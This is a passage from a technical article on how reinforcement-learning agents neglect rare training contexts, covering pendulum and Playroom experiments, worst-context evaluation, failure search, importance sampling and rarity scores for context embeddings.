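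Prioritized experience replay also helped. An agent with replay stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. With prioritization, it replays a step more often if its prediction there was far off. When Chan and colleagues removed prioritization from R2D2, a replay-based agent, its putting scores fell from 0.61 to 0.51 on all objects and from 0.44 to 0.36 on rare ones. Both scores fell by a similar proportion, so prioritization seems to have improved learning in general more than it favoured rare objects. Stronger prioritization made little difference.

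Adding a transformer memory did not improve the rare scores, although this architecture had enabled large language models to recall rare training examples. It lowered the rare lifting score from 0.59 to 0.46 and the rare Labyrinth score from 0.32 to 0.05. In Gridworld it raised the score on all situations from 0.69 to 0.82 but left the rare score at 0.22. One possible reason is that the memory covered only the current episode, so the agent could not look up a rare object it had met thousands of episodes earlier.

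The failure on rare objects may not be specific to reinforcement learning. The ray interference analysis by Schaul and colleagues predicts that a supervised learner should do better than a reinforcement-learning agent. Chan and colleagues compared the two on a task with one object on the left and one on the right. The agent had to approach the object it was told to find, and the classifier had to name the side that object was on. Both scored 1.00 on the training mix. On rare objects the agent scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.64, not far above the score from guessing, which would be 0.5 or slightly more. Frequency alone was evidently enough to cause the failure. Reinforcement learning may still have put the agent at a disadvantage that its richer data offset, since the agent saw each object from many distances and angles while the classifier saw only the first frame.

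All these scores are medians of three training runs, and Chan and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between agents. For example, the improvement from 0.24 to 0.29 in Gridworld is smaller than the typical deviation between runs (0.07). The large drops from the training mix to the rare tests are much more reliable evidence.

The effect of the skew is harder to separate from the difficulty of the rare situations. Chan and colleagues state that training on an even mix gives much better scores on rare situations, but they do not tabulate the comparison. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) provides a rough substitute. Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA on the same 30 Labyrinth tasks without a power law, and it averaged 61% of human performance, compared with 31% after skewed training. The two figures are not strictly comparable,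 because Hessel and colleagues capped the score on each task, gave the agent more actions and tuned its settings automatically during training.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm the drop. Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, used a smaller Gridworld with ten maps and ten objects on each. Plain IMPALA succeeded in 88% of episodes on the training mix, 41% when all situations were weighted equally and 0% on the rarest. The researchers could not reproduce the original results on the full-size version, so the two sets of numbers are best read separately.

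Fernandes and colleagues then gave the agent a memory that outlasts the episode, the kind of remedy Chan and colleagues had suggested. The agent could retrieve its internal state from similar past situations, and its rare score rose from 0% to 25%. Filling the memory mainly with situations that looked rare raised the equally weighted score from 52% to 66% but left the rare score at 25%. The rare score covers only four combinations of map and object, and an agent either knows a route or doesn't, so 25% probably means that it had learned one of the four. Other settings of the same method gave rare scores of 0% or 50%. A new 3D environment, with seven maps and five objects on each, gave a less coarse result, with the full method raising the rare score from 33% to 56%.

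*Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares robot policies trained on balanced and skewed data. The policies learn by imitating demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. The balanced set has 38 to 47 demonstrations for each of ten tasks. The skewed set keeps all 46 for the most common task but only 5 for the rarest, putting a wine bottle on a rack. Training on the skewed set instead of the balanced one lowered success on the rarest task from 26% to 0% and raised success on the most common task from 57% to 68%.

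The fall has several possible causes. The skewed set has 154 demonstrations instead of 435, and five may be too few to learn the wine-bottle task, however often they are sampled. That task was also the hardest under balanced training. The rise is more informative because the task that improved had the same number of demonstrations in both sets. Its share of the data grew from 11% to 30%, and the policy apparently learned it better when other tasks made up less of the training.

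In a smaller experiment by Chen, Xu and colleagues, an object stood on each side of a container, and the policy received up to 20 times as many demonstrations for one object as for the other. As the ratio grew, the robot more often started towards the common object even when the instruction named the rare one. Swapping the roles of the objects reversed the bias, so it did not come from a general preference for left or right. This resembles the learned preference for the common action in the two-action problem of *Connect the Dots*. In both cases the policy's input identified the task, and in the robot experiment, hiding the relevant part of the image made the bias stronger.

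### Even sampling with uneven results

A policy can neglect some contexts even when training samples all of them equally often. *Balanced Domain Randomization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), describes a test with 25 equally likely contexts. The task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor and hold it there. The contexts combined five masses and five lengths, each set to 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. A context encoder computed a vector from the last five states and actions and gave it to the policy, which did not receive the mass or length.

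The shared policy had an average return of −393 over all contexts, where 0 would be perfect. At length 0.1 it averaged −772, which leaves about −298 for the other 20 contexts. Specialist policies, each trained on a single context, did well at length 0.1, so a pendulum that short can be controlled. This doesn't explain why the shared policy failed there, because each specialist trained entirely on a context that made up only 4% of the shared policy's training. A simulated walking robot also did worse at the lowest gravity, with an average return of 685 against 878 overall.

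The KAIST researchers suggest that these contexts are rare in the space of context embeddings. The policy trains on them as often as on any other context, but their dynamics are unlike the rest. This could slow learning because episodes in other contexts would do little to improve the policy on the short pendulums. For example, if the 20 longer pendulums all shared one gradient direction, the five short ones shared another at right angles to it, and all gradients had equal magnitude, then 80% of the episodes would improve the policy on each longer pendulum but only 20% would improve it on each short one, even though every context supplies 4% of the episodes.

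That is a fourfold disadvantage, far milder than the skew in the Playroom, so isolation in this simple form may not account for the whole gap. The direct evidence for it is also limited. The researchers found that the embeddings of short pendulums lay further from the average. Their proposed remedy, giving distant contexts more weight in training, improved the return at length 0.1 to −671, but extra weight could help an undertrained context regardless of why it was undertrained. The encoder also learns together with the policy, so the distances partly result from the same training.

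### Short pendulums respond violently to torque

The simulator's physics offers another explanation. In *pendulum_step_numba.py*, a copy of its step function, the angular speed changes at every step according to:

new speed = speed + [ 3g/(2l) · sin θ + 3u/(m · l²) ] · Δt

Here g is gravity, l the length, m the mass, θ the angle from upright and u the motor's torque, which cannot exceed 2. The code then cuts the speed off at 8 radians per second in either direction. CARL, the software library that the KAIST researchers used to vary the pendulum, has default values of 10 for gravity and 0.05 seconds for a step. With these values, the equation gives:

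| Length | Speed added by one step of full torque, mass 0.1 | The same, mass 2.0 | Speed added by gravity when horizontal | Growth of a small lean per step without torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 15 | 7.5 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 15% |

At length 0.1, a pendulum of any mass reaches the speed limit after one step of full torque from rest. Balancing it requires small, exact corrections, and a small lean nearly doubles between one correction and the next. TD3, the learning algorithm in the test, makes balancing harder because it explores by adding random noise to the torque. Noise of 0.1 changes the speed of the lightest pendulum of this length by 15 radians per second, compared with 0.015 for a pendulum with mass and length 1.

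The speed limit can also remove the learning signal. TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of the predicted return with respect to the action. When the lightest short pendulum hangs at rest, any torque between 0.053 and 2 gives it the same speed one step later. The true slope over that range is therefore almost zero, so it does little to correct a policy that pushes much too hard.

The limit may also hide the context. After a hard push, all five short pendulums move at the same speed, although the lightest needs only a twentieth of the torque that the heaviest needs for the same effect. If the recent history contains mostly such pushes, the encoder has little information to distinguish the pendulums.

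This is consistent with the specialists' success, since a specialist doesn't have to work out its context and can spend its whole training learning to apply the right torque. But pendulums of length 0.1 are a poor test of isolation, because the same physical property makes them both unusual and hard to control.

### Differences in reward scale

Contexts can also affect training unequally because their rewards differ in size. In a standard policy-gradient method, each update is proportional to the gap between the return and the expected return. If one game awards thousands of points and another awards single points, the first can dominate the shared network's updates even if the agent plays both equally often. Update size also depends on how often a game gives rewards and how well the agent plays, since an agent that gets better at a game collects larger returns there and makes larger updates.

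Hessel and colleagues measured how much this matters by training a single policy on 57 Atari games. With the original game scores as rewards, IMPALA's median result was 0.3% of human performance. They then added PopArt, a method that keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns G in each game, and replaces the usual update with:

[ (G − μ)/σ − n(s) ] · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here n(s) is the network's prediction of the normalized return from state s, and π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also rescales the last layer of the prediction network so that its predictions in ordinary points stay the same. With PopArt, the median rose to 107%. Clipping every reward to a narrow range, a cruder remedy, brought plain IMPALA to 60%, and combining clipping with PopArt gave 111%. Clipping equalizes the size of single rewards but not how often they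 arrive, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. Mixed training of language models has a similar problem when some tasks produce larger updates than others.

This explanation fits the pendulum poorly. According to the documentation of Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, the environment that CARL modifies, the reward at each step is:

r = −(θ² + 0.1 · speed² + 0.001 · u²)

The pendulum's reward formula doesn't include mass or length, and the reward always lies between −16.27 and 0. Returns therefore can't differ between contexts by the factors of hundreds or thousands that occur in Atari. The short pendulums also had the larger losses, so if the size of returns had determined how much each context influenced training, they should have had more influence. The flat slopes described above come from the dynamics, so rescaling the rewards would not remove them.

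### Conflicting gradients

Interference between contexts is a stronger candidate, since Schaul and colleagues found it even at equal weights. The pendulum contexts differ enough to cause it. The longest and heaviest pendulum needs 8,000 times the torque of the shortest and lightest to produce the same acceleration. The right strategy also differs. In 13 of the 25 contexts, the motor is too weak to lift a hanging pendulum to the top in one push, so the policy has to rock it back and forth. At length 0.1, even the heaviest pendulum can go straight up. The same angle and speed can therefore require opposite torques, and a policy that hasn't yet learned to use its context vector will tend towards the torque that suits the majority.

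Interference could explain why the specialists succeed, since separate networks cannot interfere with each other, but the short pendulums may also have simply needed more training. Measuring the angle between the gradients from short and long pendulums would test for conflict directly. Training one shared policy on only the five short pendulums would also help identify the cause. This policy should come close to the specialists if the main problem is that short pendulums are outnumbered by contexts unlike them, but it should still perform poorly if the problem is their sensitivity to torque or the difficulty of inferring their mass. The KAIST test shows that sampling contexts evenly can still leave a solvable one far behind, but it doesn't show why.

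### Two meanings of "rare"

A context can be rare because training seldom samples it, or because it is unlike the others. The ten rarest Playroom objects are rare in the first sense, and the agent has partial success with them because it has already learned to lift other objects. A pendulum of length 0.1 is rare only in the second sense, since it appears in a fifth of all training episodes. The rarest Gridworld targets are rare in both senses, which may be why they had the lowest score in the DeepMind study. A floor with a friction value that came up once in a million episodes is no cause for concern if the policy has practised on floors with slightly higher and lower friction.

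Each kind of neglected context takes different information to detect. Counting episodes finds seldom-sampled contexts if someone has labelled them, but in the KAIST test every context would have the same count. Distance between embeddings can pick out the short pendulums without labels, but may miss a rare Playroom object that moves exactly like a common one. Neither measure would flag an Atari game that the policy neglects only because its rewards are small.

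## Measuring performance in rare and worst contexts

The direct test of whether training has neglected a context is to run the trained policy there and measure its return. Episode counts and embedding distances are only indirect signs of neglect.

### A table of every context

If the contexts can be listed, the tester first freezes the policy so that it stops learning. The tester then lists the contexts, or lays a grid over their parameters as in the KAIST pendulum test, and runs the same number of episodes in each one, however rare it was in training. The published results should include a table of the mean return, its standard error and the number of failures in each context, alongside any summary.

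Suppose the walking robot falls in 1% of its episodes on ice, and ice makes up 1% of the training mix. A tester who samples from that mix needs 10,000 episodes on average to see one fall on ice, but one who tests only on ice needs 100. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) gives the general result that when a failure needs both a rare input and a rare course of events, the two probabilities multiply. A better model of the course of events doesn't help while the tester still has to wait for the rare input.

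A grid covers only the parameters that someone thought to vary. For agents that work alongside people, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) recommends borrowing unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check each function against specific cases. Shared test sets also make results comparable. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark suite for worst-case reinforcement learning, which had long lacked a standard one.

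### What each summary leaves out

Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return*, illustrate the problem with averages by comparing two robots with the same average return. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, while the other cooks a decent breakfast every day. The paper recommends subtracting a multiple of the spread of returns from their mean. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their median. On a simulated ant with noisy actions, this spread was 119 for policies trained with SAC, a common algorithm, and 0.9 for policies trained with evolution strategies.

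That measure of spread is a poor choice for rare failures, because it is designed to ignore outliers. If all the superb breakfasts score the same, more than half the returns equal the median and the spread is zero. The corrected score then rates the two robots equally, just as the mean did. The burnt eggs would at least increase the standard deviation.

The lowest context mean depends only on the worst context, so a policy that fails in one context can get the same score as a policy that fails in ten.

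The mean of the worst k episodes depends on how many episodes the tester runs. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, the worst ten of 100 episodes average about 175 below the mean, and the worst ten of 1,000 average about 267 below, even though the policy is the same. Like CVaR over episodes, this score also mixes bad luck with bad contexts.

CVaR over contexts requires a probability for each context, which a table with equal numbers of episodes per context doesn't supply. In the earlier example, policy A scored 34 on the worst 10% of floors when floors were weighted by their training frequency. When the three floors are weighted equally, the worst 10% is all ice and the score is −200. Either weighting can be reasonable, but the score is hard to interpret unless the tester states which was used.

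Scoring a policy on the rarest fifth of contexts, as Chan and colleagues did, avoids selecting contexts whose scores were low only by chance, because the tester chooses the contexts before seeing any results. But this score detects poor performance only when it is concentrated in rare contexts, so it would have missed the short KAIST pendulums.

### The gap to a reference policy

Comparing a policy with a reference in each context helps to separate neglect from difficulty. Budhraja and colleagues use a scaled version of maximum regret that they call the robustness gap:

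Gap(π) = max [ (J_ref(c) − J(π, c)) / |J_ref(c)| ], taken over all test contexts c

J_ref(c) is the average return of the reference policy, which receives the true context, so the gap measures the largest relative loss from having to estimate the context. In the moon-landing task with varying sideways gravity, the policy with the 24% gap estimated the context with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier in the episode. With a GRU, another recurrent network, the gap was 21%, compared with 93% for a narrow feed-forward estimator and 147% for a wide one.

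Budhraja and colleagues used the gap to test a simple change to the estimator's training. They trained it in six rounds, each with new episodes collected by the latest version of the policy. Episodes from early rounds come from worse estimators and resemble actual use less closely, so after every round they deleted a random share of all stored data. If each round keeps 80%, an episode has a 41% chance of surviving four deletions, so old data fades out gradually. The average gaps over all environments were:

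| Context estimator | No deletion | Best deletion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wide feed-forward | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Narrow feed-forward | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GRU | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The abstract reports that the gap fell by 30% for feed-forward networks and 6% for recurrent ones. These look like percentage points, since the gap fell by 0.29 for the narrow network and by an average of 0.06 for the recurrent networks. In relative terms, the reductions are 35% for the narrow network, 14% for the LSTM and 10% for the GRU, while the wide network got slightly worse. The comparison also uses the best of three deletion rates but only one setting without deletion, so deletion had more chances to score well.

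Random deletion may not be the best way to thin old data. On the pendulum and moon-landing tasks, it gave the lowest gap for the LSTM, but the narrow network did better when each round trained on a random sample of everything collected so far (0.67 against 0.94). The supporting theorem is for supervised learning with a strongly convex loss. It gives conditions under which removing one random training point lowers the expected test loss. With plenty of data, those conditions require training and test data to differ. The experiments, by contrast, removed 10% to 50% of the data after each round.

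Because the gap is divided by the reference return, it depends on where the reward scale sets zero. A policy that earns 76 where the reference earns 100 has a gap of 0.24. Adding 900 points to every return reduces the gap to 0.024 without changing the behaviour. Pendulum returns are always negative, so the LSTM's gap of 1.24 with varying gravity and length means that its penalty was 2.24 times the reference's. Gaps that large weigh heavily in an average across tasks. Three of the 17 settings in the main comparison involve the pendulum, and they account for 39% of the LSTM's total gap.

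Another weakness is that the reference policy may itself do poorly in rare contexts. Budhraja and colleagues trained theirs on randomly drawn contexts with a standard algorithm, so it was also trained for average return. If such a reference returned −180 on ice where 50 was possible, policy A's return of −200 would give a gap of only 0.11. Specialists trained on one context each, like those in the KAIST test, avoid this problem but require a separate training run for every context.

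### Chance in the lowest score

Every mean in the table contains some error, and choosing the lowest favours contexts that did badly by chance. Suppose a policy is equally good in 25 contexts and single returns have a standard deviation of 100. With 100 episodes per context, each observed mean has a standard error of 10. The lowest of 25 independent normal errors is on average 1.97 standard errors below zero, so the worst observed mean will be about 20 points below the true mean, and the table will appear to contain a weak context when there is none.

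Running fresh episodes in the chosen context removes this bias if the tester reports only the new mean. Pooling 100 old episodes with 100 new ones would keep half the bias. It is also wise to retest several of the lowest contexts, because a context that really is 20 points worse than the other 24 comes out lowest in only about 52% of such tests. Retesting the lowest five with 400 episodes each halves the standard error and takes 2,000 episodes, compared with 2,500 for the original table. Choosing the lowest of those five can introduce a smaller bias of up to about 6 points, which another fresh batch would remove.

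The same effect raises the measured robustness gap, because this gap is the largest of many noisy differences. The effect is stronger for policies whose returns vary more, so two policies with the same true gap can receive different scores.

Failure counts need similar care when the count is zero. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

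p ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes in one context without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A single failure in n episodes raises this upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. For 95% confidence in all 25 contexts at once, the tester can split the 5% risk of error equally among them, which raises the limit for 100 episodes without a failure to about 6% in each context. Pooling all 2,500 failure-free episodes gives a limit of about 0.12% on the average failure rate, but one context with a 3% failure rate and 24 with none would have that same average.

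In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance of seeing even one fall requires about 330,000 episodes, which is more than the agent's entire training of fewer than 300,000.

### Searching for failures

Testing every combination on a grid is impossible when many parameters vary. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a robot's workspace with 25 numbers for object positions, camera pose, lighting and colours. Five values of each would make about 3 × 10^17 contexts. Testers can instead use an optimiser that proposes contexts, measures the policy's performance in them and moves towards those where the policy does badly.

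Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, studied agents that navigate 3D mazes and match human performance on average. By optimising the structure of the maze, they found layouts in which the agents failed to reach the goal. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, report that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, and that the failures persisted after many of the walls were removed.

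A search for low returns can also turn up impossible tasks, as it did in the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues. The simplified mazes are important evidence because their goals are reachable, so a failure in one is much more likely to come from the policy. Other agents, including some with very different architectures, failed in the same mazes, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps the training mazes, rather than an accident of one training run.

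Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. The final agent fails too rarely to supply examples, so the network learned from failures of earlier, weaker versions recorded during training. To find a failure, the search draws many starting conditions from the normal distribution, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The median numbers of episodes needed to find one failure were:

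| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving, collision with a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid, fall | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, using the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. A simpler search that replayed the starting conditions of past failures needed a median of about 10,000 humanoid episodes. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all the replayed cases but still failed in others.

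Later methods search for many different failures, since an optimiser may keep returning to the same one. Zhao and colleagues tested robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They sorted contexts into a grid of 100 × 100 cells according to the policy's internal activations at the start of the episode, and rewarded the search for finding high failure rates in cells where it had previously found few failures. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) instead sorts scenarios by measures chosen by people. In one task where a robot helps a person, the measure was the robot's confidence in a wrong goal. This measure separated failures caused by misidentifying the person's goal from failures that happened even though the robot had identified it correctly.

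Zhao and colleagues ran only four episodes per context, so the estimated failure rate for each context is rough. A context with a true failure rate of 10% has a 34% chance of showing at least one failure, which gives it a score of 25% or more. They also set the score to zero if all four episodes failed, to avoid impossible contexts and keep some successful runs for further training. If the policy fails 90% of the time in a solvable context, it has a 66% chance of failing all four episodes, so the search will often discard some of the most serious weaknesses.

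A list of failures is more useful when we know what they have in common. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) identifies shared features of failures in agents that look for objects in houses. One agent's success rate was 37.3 points lower when it had to travel much of the route before the target came into view. Another did 28.5 points worse when the target was visible from few places in its room. A tester can add such features to the original table and measure them with new episodes.

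### Estimating how often failures occur

A search deliberately visits dangerous contexts, so the share of its episodes that fail does not measure the failure rate in normal use. The predictor's output also may not be a probability. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a learned risk score to choose scenarios for a robot, and warns that because the training examples are rebalanced, the score can be used to rank scenarios but not to estimate their actual risk.

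Plain random testing gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate p but needs many episodes, roughly 1/(pε²) for a relative error of ε. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a relative error of 10% takes about ten million runs, as *SCARCE* (2026) notes for failures of image classifiers and language models.

Importance sampling reduces this cost by testing risky contexts more often and multiplying each failure by an importance weight, the context's normal probability divided by its probability in the test. If f(c) is the chance of failure in context c, the best test distribution has probabilities proportional to:

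p(c) · √f(c)

For example, suppose the robot fails in 25% of episodes on ice and in one of 10,000 elsewhere. The rule raises the share of test episodes on ice from 1% to 34%, and each failure on ice then counts as 0.03 of a failure. The estimate is as precise as one from about 12 times as many ordinary episodes.

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor in place of the unknown f. They counted the episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of attempts. Driving took 750 episodes instead of 11,000, and the humanoid took 15,000 instead of 510,000. These savings are much smaller than those from failure search. For the humanoid, finding one fall took 33 episodes, and estimating the rate of falls took about 450 times as many.

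Estimated failure rates also help in choosing between policies. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a policy that was more than three times as reliable.

Estimating how often a policy fails is harder than searching for failures because the test must include every important kind of failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this problem with a simple hand-written controller that balances a pendulum while random torques disturb it. A second policy learned to choose the disturbances at each of 20 steps so that the pendulum fell more often. Each fall was then weighted according to how likely those disturbances were in normal operation.

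The pendulum could fall to either side, at a total rate of about two in 100,000 episodes. With continuous torques, a single disturbance policy usually learned to cause falls on one side only, and its estimates were 51% too low on average. The estimates had a standard deviation of only 2% of the true rate across repeats, so their close agreement would have given false confidence. When two disturbance policies were used, each specialised in one side, and the average error fell to 10%. Random testing with the same number of episodes, 50,000, had an average error of 103%, because only about one fall would be expected in that many episodes. Corso and colleagues also report that their methods failed in early tests with many disturbance variables.

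*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models. If the test distribution gives too little probability to an important kind of failure, that failure will rarely appear, and it will get an enormous weight when it does. The paper recommends making all failures more likely by similar factors. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies a related approach to cars at a junction by training a generative model to reproduce the whole range of sensor errors that lead to collisions.

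A partial safeguard is to draw some test episodes from the normal distribution. If a share m comes from the risky distribution and the rest from the normal one, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − m). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this cap to prove an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with probability at least 1 − β:

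Limit = Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here N is the number of test episodes, Z is the mean weighted failure count, V is its sample variance, and W is the largest possible weight. In a simulated braking test, the gap between the limit and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the limit from random testing.

When no failures appear, Z and V are zero, and the limit with the cap is looser than the limit from random testing. With half the episodes from each distribution and 95% confidence, it is about 17/N, compared with 3/N from random testing. The normal episodes may also be too few to reveal a kind of failure that the risky distribution misses. Corso and colleagues tried the same safeguard and saw no improvement, possibly because none of their normal episodes included a fall.

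## Detecting rare contexts from an agent's recent experience

Testing a policy context by context requires knowing which context each episode belongs to, and training data often lacks that information. A delivery robot's logs, for example, contain its sensor readings and motor commands but not the friction of each floor, so nobody knows p(c) either. Even in a simulator, where an engineer sets every parameter, the engineer can't tell from the settings which contexts have unusual dynamics, as the short pendulums in the KAIST test showed. A training method that gives such contexts more weight must first estimate how unusual the current context is from the agent's recent experience.

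### From recent steps to an embedding

The pendulum agent in *Balanced Domain Randomization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a context encoder for this. Each time the agent acts:

1. The program collects the last five state-action pairs. A state is the sine and cosine of the angle plus the angular speed, and an action is one torque, which makes 20 numbers.
2. The encoder, a network with layers of 256, 128, 64 and 10 units, turns them into a context embedding z of 10 numbers.
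3. The policy receives the current state together with z and chooses the next torque.

An agent's recent experience can reveal its context because consecutive states show how far a known torque moved the pendulum, which depends on the pendulum's mass and length. Every step produces a new embedding, so each context appears as a cloud of points, and a rarity score measures how unusual each point is.

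The KAIST researchers found that five pairs were enough, but other tasks need more. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested different window lengths on two simulated walking robots. Ten steps gave poor or unstable training, 50 worked best, and 70 diluted the most recent evidence. The encoder in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) accepts any number of transitions. It makes a separate Gaussian estimate of z from each transition and multiplies the estimates together, so N estimates with variance σ² each give a combined variance of σ²/N.

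### Three ways to train the encoder

The KAIST encoder learns from the policy's own loss, so it keeps whatever helps raise the return. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) train a much larger memory the same way in *METTA*. Han and Feng instead train theirs on the losses of the networks that predict future reward and safety cost, and add a penalty for storing more than those networks need.

A second approach trains the encoder to predict what happens next. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) minimises the average of:

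‖ o(t+1) − f(o(t), a(t), z(t)) ‖²

Here o is the observation, a the action and f a prediction network trained together with the encoder. The embedding then has to encode the information about the dynamics that the current observation and action leave out. *MAVEN* (2026), on agile drone flight, also predicts the reward and adds a loss that keeps the encoder from mapping all tasks to a single point.

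Results from Benad and colleagues suggest that training with either a prediction loss or the policy loss can work. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, a plain encoder trained with a prediction loss averaged 0.72 across their tasks. A recurrent agent trained through its policy loss averaged 0.73, the same as a policy given the true context. Domain randomization without any context averaged 0.52. The recurrent agent was much larger and used a different learning algorithm, so the near tie is weak evidence about which loss is better.

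Contrastive training compares embeddings with each other. It takes two stretches of experience i and j from the same context and minimises:

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/λ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/λ) ], summed over all other stretches k in the batch

The function sim is the cosine similarity, and λ sets how sharply the loss separates near embeddings from far ones. The loss pulls embeddings from the same context together and pushes all others apart. Xu and colleagues combined it with a prediction loss and the policy's loss. Leaving out the contrastive loss lowered the return on all four of their robots, from 4,884 to 2,462 on one of them.

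The contrastive method requires labels showing which stretches of experience share the same dynamics. A simulator can provide these, but logs from real operation often lack them. The contrastive loss also pushes embeddings to spread evenly over a sphere, which may help the policy but could weaken a score that identifies rare contexts by how sparsely their region is filled.

### Five rarity scores

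If the contexts have labels, no encoder is necessary. The simplest score is the inverse of the observed frequency:

Rarity(c) = N / n(c)

A context c can be scored by its inverse frequency, N/n(c), where N is the number of episodes and n(c) is the number in context c. If a robot walks on ice in 1% of episodes and on dry floor in 90%, ice scores 100 and dry floor 1.1. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) uses a milder version, the inverse square root of the frequency, to balance successful and failed episodes. In the robot example, this would reduce the ratio of the ice score to the dry-floor score from 90 to about 9.5.

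Without labels, the KAIST researchers use the Mahalanobis distance of an embedding from the mean embedding z̄:

D(z) = √[ (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄) ]

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each of the ten numbers varies and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse puts distance in units of the usual spread, so a small deviation adds a lot to the distance if it is in a direction where embeddings hardly vary.

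The encoder changes with every update, so an exact mean and covariance would require re-encoding every stored history each time. The KAIST researchers avoid this with running estimates from each training batch:

z̄(new) = 0.05 · (batch mean) + 0.95 · z̄(old)

Σ(new) = 0.05 · (batch covariance) + 0.95 · Σ(old)

The latest 14 batches together carry about half of the weight.

*Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies the same distance directly to wave height and wind speed and converts it to a rarity score between 0 and 1. For two variables with a Gaussian distribution, the score is 1 − exp(−D²/2), so a distance of 2.45 gives a rarity of 0.95.

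The other three scores are computed from an embedding's neighbours. The k-th-neighbour score is the distance r from z to the k-th closest stored embedding. *DistAL* (2026), which fine-tunes robot policies that act on camera images, found that a nearest-neighbour distance predicted policy failure better than the other common measures of unfamiliarity it tested. That is encouraging, although detecting unfamiliar images is different from detecting rare dynamics.

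A density score estimates how densely embeddings are packed around z and treats z as rare when the density is low. In two dimensions, the distance r to the k-th neighbour already gives a rough estimate, k/(N·π·r²). The fifth score groups the embeddings into clusters, then applies inverse frequency to the clusters as if they were labels.

### A rare context between two common ones

Suppose 1,000 two-dimensional embeddings form three round clusters. Two clusters of 495 are centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and a cluster of 10 is centred at (0, 0). Each has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The overall mean is (0, 0), the centre of the smallest cluster, and the overall variance is 25.75 horizontally and 1 vertically.

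| Measure | Middle of a large cluster | Middle of the small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from the mean | 0.99 | 0 |
| Distance to the 20th neighbour | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| Density | 0.079 | 0.0016 |
| Cluster's share of embeddings | 49.5% | 1% |

Distance from the mean does not detect the rare context, because its embeddings are closer to the mean on average than the common ones (D² of 1.04, against 2.01). The other measures do detect it, but a density score also wrongly flags about 20 embeddings at the edges of the large clusters, where the data are sparser than in the middle of the rare context's small cluster.

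Failing to detect the rare context is harmless if what the policy learns in the two common contexts also works in the rare one. But the rare context may require behaviour that isn't halfway between the behaviours suited to the common ones, even when its embedding is halfway between theirs.

Neighbour and density scores can also miss a rare context if its embeddings are tightly clustered. When the small cluster's standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, its density rises to 0.16, twice that in the middle of a large cluster. The distance to the fifth neighbour falls to 0.12, slightly below the 0.14 in a large cluster. The distance to the 20th neighbour still reveals the rare context, because each member has only nine others close by and the rest of its 20 nearest neighbours are in the large clusters. So k should exceed the number of embeddings a rare context is likely to have, which is hard to ensure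 when that number is unknown.

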